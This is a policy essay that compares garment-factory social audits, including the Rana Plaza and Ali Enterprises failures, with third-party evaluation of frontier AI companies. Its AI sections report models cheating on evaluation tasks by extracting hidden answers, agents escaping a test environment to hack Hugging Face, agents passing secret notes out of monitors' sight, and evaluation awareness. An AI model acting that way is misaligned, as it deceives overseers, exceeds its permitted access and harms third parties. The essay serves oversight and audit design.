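# What the failures of garment-factory audits predict for third-party audits of AI models

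## How factory audits and AI model audits are done

Since the 1990s, clothing brands have relied on social audits to show that the factories that make their clothes are safe and lawful. A social audit is a private inspection of a workplace against a code of conduct on labour and safety, and the brand or the factory itself usually orders it. Auditors had inspected factories in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh before it collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. They had also inspected the Ali Enterprises factory in Pakistan before a fire there killed more than 250 people in 2012. Human Rights Watch, in *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), dates much of the later scrutiny of social audits to these disasters.

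A similar trade is forming around artificial intelligence. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, let outside organisations test their models or review their safety practices. The companies often set the terms on which these third-party evaluators work. Whether the evaluators are likely to miss problems as factory auditors did depends a good deal on what each kind of auditor does.

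### Why brands began to audit

As brands moved their sewing abroad, often to countries with weak labour inspection, campaigners and journalists reported on the conditions there. Levi Strauss wrote a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1991, and Nike followed in 1992. A code alone did little to show whether suppliers followed it, so brands began hiring private firms to check. Human Rights Watch, which interviewed 20 current or former auditors and 23 people from clothing suppliers and brands, says that in theory these checks supplement government inspection.

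Factory auditing grew into an industry with revenue of more than $300 million a year, according to the auditors' trade association. One big firm carried out 16,795 standard audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006.

### One ordinary audit

A brand may require a garment factory to be audited before it will place an order, or the factory may order an audit itself to show buyers. Either the brand or the factory may pay. In a 2021 academic analysis of a supplier that produced for 70 brands, cited by Human Rights Watch, the brand made the factory pay the auditors in nearly half the cases, and an audit cost between $645 and $3,700.

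That money pays for a few days of auditing at most. The length depends on the size of the workforce and the rules of the audit programme, and competition shortens it. An auditing expert with decades in the business told Human Rights Watch that a firm offering three days has to compete with firms that will do the job in a day or half a day. He also described an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. He said clients order something that thorough when a story reaches the front page or the United States threatens an import ban.

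Auditors may visit a factory on a date it knows, within a window it knows, or unannounced. After meeting the managers, they walk the site, looking at sewing floors, stairways, exits, fire extinguishers and perhaps a dormitory. They then compare payroll with time cards to check whether the factory pays the minimum wage and overtime, and look through personnel files to check whether any workers are under age. They also interview a sample of workers, commonly on the premises, because a short visit leaves no time to meet them somewhere safer. Auditors are supposed to check the findings from the tour, records and interviews against one another, so that a worker's mention of Sunday shifts, for example, would expose time cards that omit them.

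Before leaving, the auditors go through their findings with management. Depending on the programme, the result is a grade, a pass or fail, or a list of breaches sorted by seriousness. The breaches go into a corrective action plan, a schedule of what the factory should change and by when. The auditors report to whoever paid for the audit, but they cannot enforce the plan. Remediation (fixing the problems) is up to the factory and its customers. Nobody publishes the report. Human Rights Watch could study 50 such reports because a European brand handed them over in 2018 on condition of anonymity, with the factories' names blacked out.

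Factory audits differ in whose code they apply and who sees the result. In the simplest arrangement, auditors check the factory against a single brand's code and report to that brand, so a factory with ten customers may face ten audits a year. Shared schemes developed partly to reduce this duplication. One of the best known is amfori BSCI, the Business Social Compliance Initiative, which a Brussels trade association now called amfori launched in 2003. Its members, mostly importers and retailers, adopt a common code. Approved firms audit factories against the code and grade them from A to E, and members can look up the results for factories they buy from.

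Unlike BSCI, which gives a grade, the SA8000 standard leads to a certificate. Social Accountability International, a New York nonprofit that then had a different name, first issued the standard in 1997. A factory applies to an accredited certification body, pays for the audit and, if it satisfies the auditors, receives a certificate valid for three years, with follow-up visits in between. According to Human Rights Watch, certifiers normally give a factory time to correct the problems found in the first audit before they decide. The factory can show the certificate to anyone as an assurance about the years ahead, whereas a BSCI grade records how a factory looked on the days of the audit, for buyers who know the scheme.

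### An AI assessment, taken in the same order

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It was a typical AI assessment, which tests a model around the time of its release. OpenAI arranged the access and decided what it would include. OpenAI described its general payment policy in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under that policy, it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or as free use of its models, and payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it.

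METR's staff had a remote connection to the model instead of a site tour. They could query the final checkpoint (the saved version of the model that the company releases) and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. They could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. As in a factory audit, some of the evidence came from the audited company. Instead of payroll records, OpenAI supplied answers to a questionnaire, its own benchmark scores and accounts of incidents inside the company.

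METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the task length, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated repeatedly, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a horizon of about 11 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR said none of these estimates was robust.

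METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this partly on the scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI wrote the framework to set out which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, so METR was measuring OpenAI against the company's own rules, much as a factory auditor measures a supplier against a brand's code.

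AI assessment has no settled equivalent of the corrective action plan. The nearest thing at OpenAI is a principle it published in September 2026, that assessors should allow time for the problems they find to be fixed before publishing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). AI assessors do publish their findings, which is a large difference from the clothing trade. Anyone can read METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

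### Testing a model, reviewing a report, assessing a company

Some tests are too expensive for outsiders to run. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make them with further training. Few organisations outside the big companies could run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and had outside experts review the method and results over several weeks. It changed parts of the procedure on their advice and explained why it did not follow the rest.

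Reviews of a company's own risk report work in a similar way. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and the safeguards around them, and METR has reviewed several. For a 2025 pilot, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, so this kind of review is closer to a factory audit than a model test is. For the February 2026 report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* relied on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. METR also reaches its own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's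 early warning threshold.

An assessment of the company also covers how it trains, uses and monitors its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, which no test of a released model could settle. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, argues more generally in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) that the risks depend on how developers use and govern their models internally, so evaluators need access to systems, staff and documents much as an employee has. Evaluators who work inside a company for a period with such access are called embedded evaluators. GovAI wants them to assess at least the monitoring of AI agents the company uses internally, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the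 aims their developers intended. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

AI has no equivalent yet of SA8000. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Factory auditors say much the same about access to workers.

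### Who does the work, and on whose money

The field is small, and the same few organisations recur. METR, the most prominent, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It is not funded audit by audit. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for its current assessment there, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research specialises in the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. It started in London in 2023 on philanthropic grants and now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

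Commercial firms have also entered the field. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and Mowshowitz (2026) relays a report in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture among the company's evaluators, alongside SecureBio, which works on biological risks.

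Two government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation grew out of an institute at the Commerce Department's standards agency. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs fees from companies. The garment industry had no real equivalent, because the public labour inspectorates were weak, which had created the demand for private audits.

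### The pledges of autumn 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). That changed quickly after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, without being told to, had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

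On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", citing the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for its rivals. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day.

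By September 15, OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that would make embedded evaluators compulsory (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). At the end of the month, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

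On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members, with company equipment and workspace. On November 5, METR published its assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic and its review of the August Risk Report.

OpenAI named its assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four agreements differ a good deal:

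- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims, among them that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. This follows the design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims.
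- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI also intends to have METR assess its monitoring.
- Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to examine the tests that OpenAI itself uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which leads Mowshowitz to compare the arrangement to contract work.

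Several safety researchers told NPR that this fell well short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The accord gained deadlines on December 3. Each of the six signatories is to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by the end of January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before any audit takes place.

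### Who is who

The roles in the clothing trade map onto AI, except that an AI company is both brand and factory. It writes the code of conduct, makes the product and invites the auditor. A clothing brand that reads a bad report can press its supplier to improve and eventually move its orders elsewhere, but an AI company has no other supplier, and the bad report is about itself. The worker's role also changes. Garment workers know the conditions from inside and are endangered by them, whereas AI can also endanger people who have no inside knowledge.

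| Clothing | Part in the audit | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | Sets the code and relies on the audit to reassure the public | The AI company, through its own safety framework |
| Factory | Makes the product and lets the auditor in | The same AI company, with its models, training runs and staff |
| Auditor | Inspects and reports | The third-party evaluator |
| Worker | Knows the conditions and bears the danger | Employees, who know the conditions; the wider public, who share the danger |
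| Consumer | Buys the product without seeing the report | Users and business customers, who can often read a report with parts removed |

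## Hazards outside the scope of the audit

An auditor can miss a deadly hazard because nobody asked them to look for it (a scope failure) or because they were supposed to look for it but did not find it (a detection failure). If a fire inspector walks past a locked exit, that is a detection failure. Missing a weak foundation would be a scope failure, because the inspector was asked to check only fire safety.

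More time and better training help auditors find hazards that are already on their list, but not hazards that nobody put there. Who is to blame for a missed hazard also depends on whether it was in scope, so after a disaster the auditor has a reason to say it was not, while the victims have a reason to say the auditor was careless. The auditor's written assignment should show who is right, but in the garment industry it is usually confidential.

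### Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza stood in Savar, an industrial town on the edge of Dhaka. Its owner, Sohel Rana, had built it for shops and offices and had added upper floors without a valid permit. By 2013 it had eight storeys, with a ninth under construction. Shops and a bank used the lower floors, and five garment factories were above them. The original design had not allowed for the weight of the factories' thousands of workers, their machines and the large diesel generators they used during the frequent power cuts.

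Auditors had visited at least two of the five factories in the building. TÜV India, an affiliate of the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland, audited Phantom Apparel in June 2012, according to the OECD's account of a later complaint. A member of the BSCI scheme had ordered the audit. The French firm Bureau Veritas audited another of the factories. According to *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019), a report by the international labour-rights network Clean Clothes Campaign, Bureau Veritas overlooked several obvious building violations.

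On April 23, 2013, cracks opened in the building's walls and pillars. An engineer inspected them and judged the building unsafe, and everyone left. The bank and the shops stayed shut the next day. Rana insisted that the building was sound, and factory managers ordered their workers back, and some threatened to withhold pay. On the morning of April 24, the power failed, the generators started up, and the building collapsed within minutes. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that tracks complaints against companies, counts 1,138 dead, including at least 39 children, and 2,500 injured. Other counts of the dead are slightly lower.

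TÜV Rheinland said the building's structure was outside its assignment. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that the company said it had used BSCI's audit tools and procedures, and that this system did not cover fire and building safety. By this account, the audit missed the danger only because of its scope. The argument has some force, because social auditors are rarely structural engineers and cannot work out the load on a pillar by walking across a sewing floor. The client had also ordered an audit of one tenant, while the danger was in the landlord's building.

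Survivors and campaign groups complained to the German government about the audit in 2016, and mediation ended without agreement. One complainant was the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal organisation in Berlin. In *More for show than safety*, ECCHR accepts for the sake of argument that nobody had asked TÜV to assess the structure, but asks why TÜV's report then described the quality of the construction as good. That is hard to explain on TÜV's account, because an auditor who rates the construction makes it part of the audit, at least for anyone who reads the rating.

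ECCHR also accuses the auditors of failing to report child labour, discrimination against women, forced overtime and the absence of trade unions. BSCI's code covers all of these, so if the auditors missed them, the same audit failed to detect problems within its scope. The children among the dead make the child labour charge plausible but do not prove it, because the figure for child deaths covers the whole building and the collapse came ten months after the auditors' visit.

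The two kinds of failure are also harder to separate than TÜV's defence suggests. ECCHR lists "workplace health and safety" among BSCI's requirements, and most people would assume that phrase covers whether the building is structurally sound. ECCHR also complains that the auditors did not challenge the lack of a valid building permit. Auditors routinely go through payroll and personnel files, so they could have asked for the permit without knowing any engineering.

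ECCHR also argues that the auditors should have noticed how little the workers knew about their rights, including the right to stay out of a clearly dilapidated building. The workers had seen the cracks, but they went in on April 24 because their managers told them to. More of them might have refused with a union's support. A good audit of labour rights could therefore have saved lives even without a structural inspection.

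Outsiders could not check what TÜV had been assigned to do. In July 2015, more than two years after the collapse, ECCHR and its partners were still asking BSCI to disclose the auditing contract and the report.

### Ali Enterprises

Scope is a much weaker defence in the case of Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi that produced mostly for the German discount chain KiK. A fire there on September 11, 2012 killed more than 250 people, many of them from smoke. Bars covered the windows, and survivors described locked exits.

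About three weeks earlier, the factory had obtained an SA8000 certificate after an inspection overseen by the Italian firm RINA. SA8000 requires a factory to provide a safe and healthy workplace and to take effective steps to prevent accidents and injuries, so checking the exits was part of the inspectors' job. The inspection failed to detect hazards that were within its scope. Clean Clothes Campaign says the inspectors failed to notice "a number of glaring safety defects".

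A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. No auditor could have foreseen that, but it hardly changes the judgement on the audit, because exits have to work whatever starts a fire, and anyone walking around the factory could see the bars on the windows.

Clean Clothes Campaign attributes much of the problem to auditors' lack of skill. It says many social auditors lack even basic training in workplace hazards and rely on a short, incomplete checklist. It wants audit firms to send people with relevant expertise, such as engineers to assess structural safety. Sending more auditors of the usual kind may achieve very little. At the Hansae factory in Vietnam, more than 25 audits in 2015, by firms including SGS, Elevate, Bureau Veritas and UL, failed to detect and address wage theft, forced overtime, excessive heat and the firing of pregnant workers. The Worker Rights Consortium,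 an independent monitoring group, uncovered these abuses after two strikes.

Clean Clothes Campaign chose these cases because the audits had failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often audits fail. They do show that a report can omit a hazard that is in plain view and on the audit's checklist.

### How a narrow pass becomes a general one

TÜV's auditors presumably knew that they had not tested the pillars. The danger lay in what other people concluded from their visit.

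An auditor writes a report for one client, under a contract that sets out what to examine. The audit scheme turns the report into a grade or a database entry, which other buyers look up. A brand that buys from the factory then tells its customers that it monitors its suppliers. The limits of the audit are in the contract and perhaps in the report, but a buyer who sees only the entry cannot easily learn them, and shoppers learn even less.

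Each party can also benefit from the broader reading without lying. Third-party audit reports are required for garment production in Bangladesh, according to The Daily Star's *Questions over German inspector's certification for Rana Plaza factory*, so a factory needs one whatever it covers. TÜV Rheinland advertised its reports as "a passport for the world market". BSCI stressed that it awarded no official seal, but ECCHR says companies used BSCI's approval to show that they were working towards fair conditions and industrial safety.

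A pass can also become outdated while it is still valid. According to ECCHR, audit results stay valid in BSCI's database for three years, and an owner can add a floor to the factory in that time.

AI companies, too, often use benchmarks to test their systems on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims, according to *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, Stanford HAI. To judge such claims, Stanford HAI recommends asking what exactly the company is claiming, what it tested, and what evidence connects the two.

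*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) makes much the same point with an example from biology. Suppose researchers find less of a protein in treated cells than in untreated cells and report that the treatment suppresses the protein's production. They measured only the amount of protein present, and the treated cells might be making just as much as before but breaking it down faster.

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Someone who hears only that an outside evaluator found the model below the critical level could easily conclude that METR had found it safe. But METR's conclusion did not address theft, misuse, mental health and many other hazards.

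### What happens before the final checkpoint

A test of the final checkpoint shortly before release examines the version customers will use, but not how the company trained it or what its employees and automated systems were doing with earlier versions. METR argued in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before public release. The UK government's testers, UK AISI, had also suggested testing whenever a model passes the previous best during training, and again after significant changes to a released system or to the tools available around it.

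According to Apollo Research, tests of a model's final checkpoint leave out important risks. Some of the most severe may arise while a company is using the model internally, often long before release. A model with aims its developers did not intend might start running inside the company without authorisation, or tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Testing the finished model cannot show whether the company monitors every place where the model runs, or what staff do when they see something worrying.

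Apollo also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. This is a problem of detection, so giving evaluators a wider scope does not remove it. The evaluator is looking for the right hazard, but the model may behave differently during the test.

Some evidence suggests that training deserves separate attention. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for, or over what OpenAI's leadership says it wants. An evaluator who sees only the final checkpoint might notice this preference but would struggle to tell when it began or which part of the training produced it.

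The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an example of this gap. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into the company's systems. Underhill (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, reports that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

Apollo says final-checkpoint tests could not have caught this. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because embedded evaluation is its business, but the conclusion seems right. A model that nobody plans to release never gets a pre-release test. At most, such tests may reveal a similar tendency in a related model. METR's June evaluation had already found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating repeatedly on its tasks, which was a reason to worry about other models inside the company, but METR's tests could not show what those models were doing.

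The trouble also began well before the break-in. OpenAI's agents had been passing secret notes for months, according to *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026). Those notes were out of scope for outside testers with access only to finished models, but they were a detection failure for OpenAI if its own monitoring was supposed to catch them.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, cites disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked third parties during testing. Jake Taylor set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, credits the three companies for reporting the incidents but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

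Everyone could see that Rana Plaza had collapsed, and journalists and campaigners could then look for the audits. By contrast, outsiders might never hear about a serious failure in an AI company's internal systems, and then nobody would ask what the evaluators had missed. Even in the Hugging Face incident, where there was a victim, the public relied on OpenAI for much of the story. In July, OpenAI blamed two of its most capable models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). The role of the internal research model appeared in a technical report the following month.

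### Being inside the company

Embedded evaluation is the obvious response because it can cover training runs and internal use, but access alone does not show that evaluators would find a hazard. TÜV's auditors had been inside Rana Plaza before it collapsed. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the think tank Brookings, raised this objection in September, after the companies had promised outsiders access to their operations. The public also needs to know what the evaluators examined, how, and what they would have seen if something had been wrong.

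Apollo Research favours embedding but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Its answer is to test the developer's safety claims one by one. This has an advantage over an open-ended visit because, once a claim is written down, readers can see what the evaluators were looking for and compare the claim with the evidence.

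Testing only the developer's claims also allows scope failures to return. Developers make claims about the hazards they have thought of, and perhaps about those they expect to have under control. An evaluator who tests only those claims will miss any hazard they don't cover. The owner of Rana Plaza would have had no reason to object to an audit of his tenants' time cards, since it would not have examined the building's structure. Evaluators need to be able to add their own claims to the list, or at least to publish which claims they think are missing.

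Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI has "scoped rules of access", so some things will be off limits. But OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. If Apollo uses that right fully, readers will have an explanation of the audit's limits, which buyers of clothes from Rana Plaza never had.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how a plain statement of scope can help readers see what an investigation left out. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, begin by listing the dates they covered, June 26 to July 13, and add that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They also say what kind of information OpenAI removed. Anyone who has read that the agents exchanged notes for months can see that the investigation covers only the last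 few weeks and gives no assurance about the spring, however good it is on those weeks.

The need to protect trade secrets is a reason to disclose less. Apollo Research suggests that an independent reviewer could examine sensitive details of a training run and report only the conclusion, which would make a developer's claims more credible without revealing its methods. This is sensible, but readers tend to read too much into a bare conclusion, so the reviewer should also publish the question and the limits of the review. Neither need reveal much about how the company trains its models.

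### Auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published six months before the Hugging Face incident, is the fullest proposal for closing these gaps. It proposes that private auditors examine a company's safety and security as a whole instead of one model at a time. The auditors would verify the company's claims and measure its practices against regulations, the industry's best practice and its own policies. Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get some of this auditing work.

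Their main reason is what they call an abstraction error, which means judging the whole of something by examining only one part or a simplified version. Rana Plaza is an almost literal example, because the auditors examined a tenant and the buyers drew conclusions about a workplace, but the hazard was in the building. In AI, Brundage and colleagues say that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and the company's governance. They point out that a model can do harm even if the company never puts it into a product for outside users, and OpenAI's research model later did harm in this way.

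They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, for example in cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system itself
- failures of information security, such as theft of a model or of user data
- social effects that emerge from use, such as addiction or help with self-harm

Two further proposals address what went wrong in Savar. The first is that auditors should be free to adjust the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected, so that an auditor who came to check overtime and saw a crack could investigate it. The second is that findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. A new floor on a factory or a new training run for a model could then end a pass long before three years were up.

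The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a more complete look at risks across the company. The paper recommends that every frontier company begin at AAL-1 and that those with the most advanced models aim to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

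Stating the level of scrutiny would help stop people from reading a narrow pass as a general one. A buyer looking at a BSCI grade could see how well a factory had done but not how thoroughly it had been audited. If buyers could have read in the entry for Phantom Apparel that auditors spent a short time on labour conditions, relied on the factory's documents and did not assess the building's structure, a careful buyer might have asked who had assessed it.

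A level is still a single label, though, and labels get repeated without their qualifications. "AAL-2" describes how thorough the audit was, not how well the company did, so a company could do badly in an AAL-2 audit. Many people will read it as a grade anyway, particularly if companies put the number in their announcements, much as factories showed their certificates to buyers. The label also combines how widely the auditors looked with how strong their evidence was, and readers need to keep these apart. For example, an audit could have excellent evidence about biological misuse but not cover uncontrolled agents on the company's network.

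Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its scope alongside the level, in a standard format. The two need to stay together when a journalist or a customer repeats the result. A short list of what the auditors did not examine, placed next to the level, would probably help more than a finer scale. The list is especially important because the proposal allows companies to publish summaries or redacted versions while boards and executives get the full report, and limits are most likely to be left out of a summary.

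Assurance levels would help less when auditors miss hazards. The SA8000 certificate at Ali Enterprises implied a thorough safety check, and assigning that inspection a high assurance level would only have made the mistaken certificate more convincing. An auditor who misses a locked exit will also tend to overrate their own audit, so somebody else has to check the level. The paper suggests a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation.

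The proposal is also vague about who ensures that the audits together cover every risk. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may concentrate on one area, provided that auditors as a group cover everything, but at present nobody is responsible for checking that they do. The four agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026 concentrate on misbehaviour by models, which is only one of the paper's four kinds of risk. The company's defences against theft could go unexamined even if each assessor did its part well. The auditors at Rana Plaza divided the work in a similar way. They inspected individual factories, and nobody was responsible for inspecting the building as a whole.

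## Inspections announced in advance

An auditor looking for the right hazard can still miss it if the factory knows when to hide it. A factory knows the date of an announced audit and the window, perhaps a few weeks long, of a semi-announced one, but it gets no warning of an unannounced one. Announced audits remain common, according to *Hidden Harm* (2021), a report by Transparentem, an American nonprofit that investigates abuses in supply chains.

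Advance notice lets managers have payroll records ready and the right people on site, and Transparentem thinks an announced visit can signal trust in a long-standing supplier. But notice also gives a factory time to stage compliance, that is, to follow the rules, or seem to, only while the auditors are there.

### How a factory gets ready

Transparentem's investigators interviewed hundreds of garment workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar from 2016 onwards, always away from the workplace and without the employer's knowledge. They had no standard questions about audits, and many interviews never touched on the subject, but workers at most of the nearly 20 factories and mills described attempts to deceive auditors. Without standard questions, the investigators couldn't measure how many workers saw such attempts, but they were also less likely to have prompted these accounts. Three manufacturing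 groups in India and two factories elsewhere denied the findings.

At almost every site in India and Myanmar, workers said managers hid young employees during audits or told them to stay away. The young employees waited in dormitories, bathrooms, a pump room and a cellar. A 14-year-old in India said managers locked her and others in a room until the auditors had gone. In Myanmar, a manager put a young worker on night shifts because auditors came during the day.

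Other workers stayed on the sewing floor with prepared answers for auditors. Some had memorised false dates of birth, and others had instructions to say that they never worked on Sundays. One auditor told Human Rights Watch that when workers deny doing overtime, the next question is whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday. A few workers in Myanmar said their factory paid between two and six times the daily minimum wage to people who answered well. Many needed no payment, because they expected to lose their jobs if the factory failed the audit and lost its orders.

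Some factories keep a second set of books to show auditors, with shorter hours and higher wages than the real ones. Auditors sent by buyers after Transparentem's investigation found that one Indian manufacturer kept two sets of records, which had hidden workers' true hours from earlier auditors. The manufacturer said it kept the duplicate in case its attendance system failed.

A factory can also keep auditors away from the building where violations happen. If it has more orders than its staff can sew within legal hours, it can pass some of the work to a subcontractor the brand doesn't know about. The auditors then see accurate time cards at the main factory, while the illegal overtime happens at the subcontractor's. Transparentem also reports that consultants in India and China have taken auditors to "show factories" instead of the ones they meant to inspect.

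Such consultants make a business of doctoring records, coaching workers, clearing blocked exits and unlocking doors for audits. An auditing expert told Human Rights Watch that they are especially common in China but also work in Bangladesh, India and Malaysia. An auditor who finds every exit open on the day of the audit learns very little about whether workers could escape a fire six months later.

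Auditors have a motive to blame their own misses on deceitful factories, and those who spoke to Human Rights Watch did so anonymously. But Human Rights Watch also interviewed 46 garment workers in Myanmar and India, and its research found that managers coached workers in Cambodia, Bangladesh and India. The workers who spoke to Transparentem described much the same practices.

### How often the records are unreliable

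Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, has the largest body of evidence. An auditing company he does not name gave Cornell the results of its audits from 2011 to 2017, according to the Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’*. The Fashion Law, a trade website, puts the total at 40,458 audits. Transparentem cites Kuruvilla as finding that 45% relied on falsified or unreliable information, while the Toronto Star reports 41%.

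The average mostly reflects audits in China and India. The two countries accounted for 31,652 of the audits, more than three quarters of the total, and over half of those were unreliable, according to *Why apparel brands’ efforts to police their supply chains aren’t working*, The Conversation's summary of the research. The unreliable share was lower across the other countries combined.

An audit can be unreliable without being falsified, and some of these factories may simply have kept bad records. But the unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones did, and honest mistakes would not favour the factory so consistently. The count also leaves out undetected forgeries, so the true share could be higher. Since the figures cover audits in general, they show how much bad information auditors receive, but not how much of it is due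 to advance notice.

Interviews at the factory can fail just as badly as records. ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, surveyed workers in India separately from its audits, and 28% reported sexual harassment. Only 0.8% of its audits in India detected inhumane treatment of any kind, according to Human Rights Watch. One would expect the audit figure to be higher, because each audit covers a whole factory.

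More time helps auditors find problems. Transparentem describes two audits of the same site, which had between 1,500 and 2,000 workers. One team interviewed 135 workers in four hours and found no major problems. Another interviewed 210 over two and a half days, including some individually for half an hour, and found several.

### Why staging is cheaper

Suppose that following the rules costs a factory 100 a year, and that it loses 400 if auditors catch it breaking them. The chance of a visit each year is 0.3. If visits are unannounced, a factory that ignores the rules can expect to lose 0.3 × 400 = 120 a year, so it does better to spend the 100. If the auditors announce their visit and the factory can convincingly appear compliant by spending 5, it passes the audit and saves 95 compared with following the rules.

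| What the factory does | Expected yearly cost without notice | Expected yearly cost with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules all year | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the rules and hides nothing | 120 | 120 |
| Stages compliance for the visit | Not possible | 5 |

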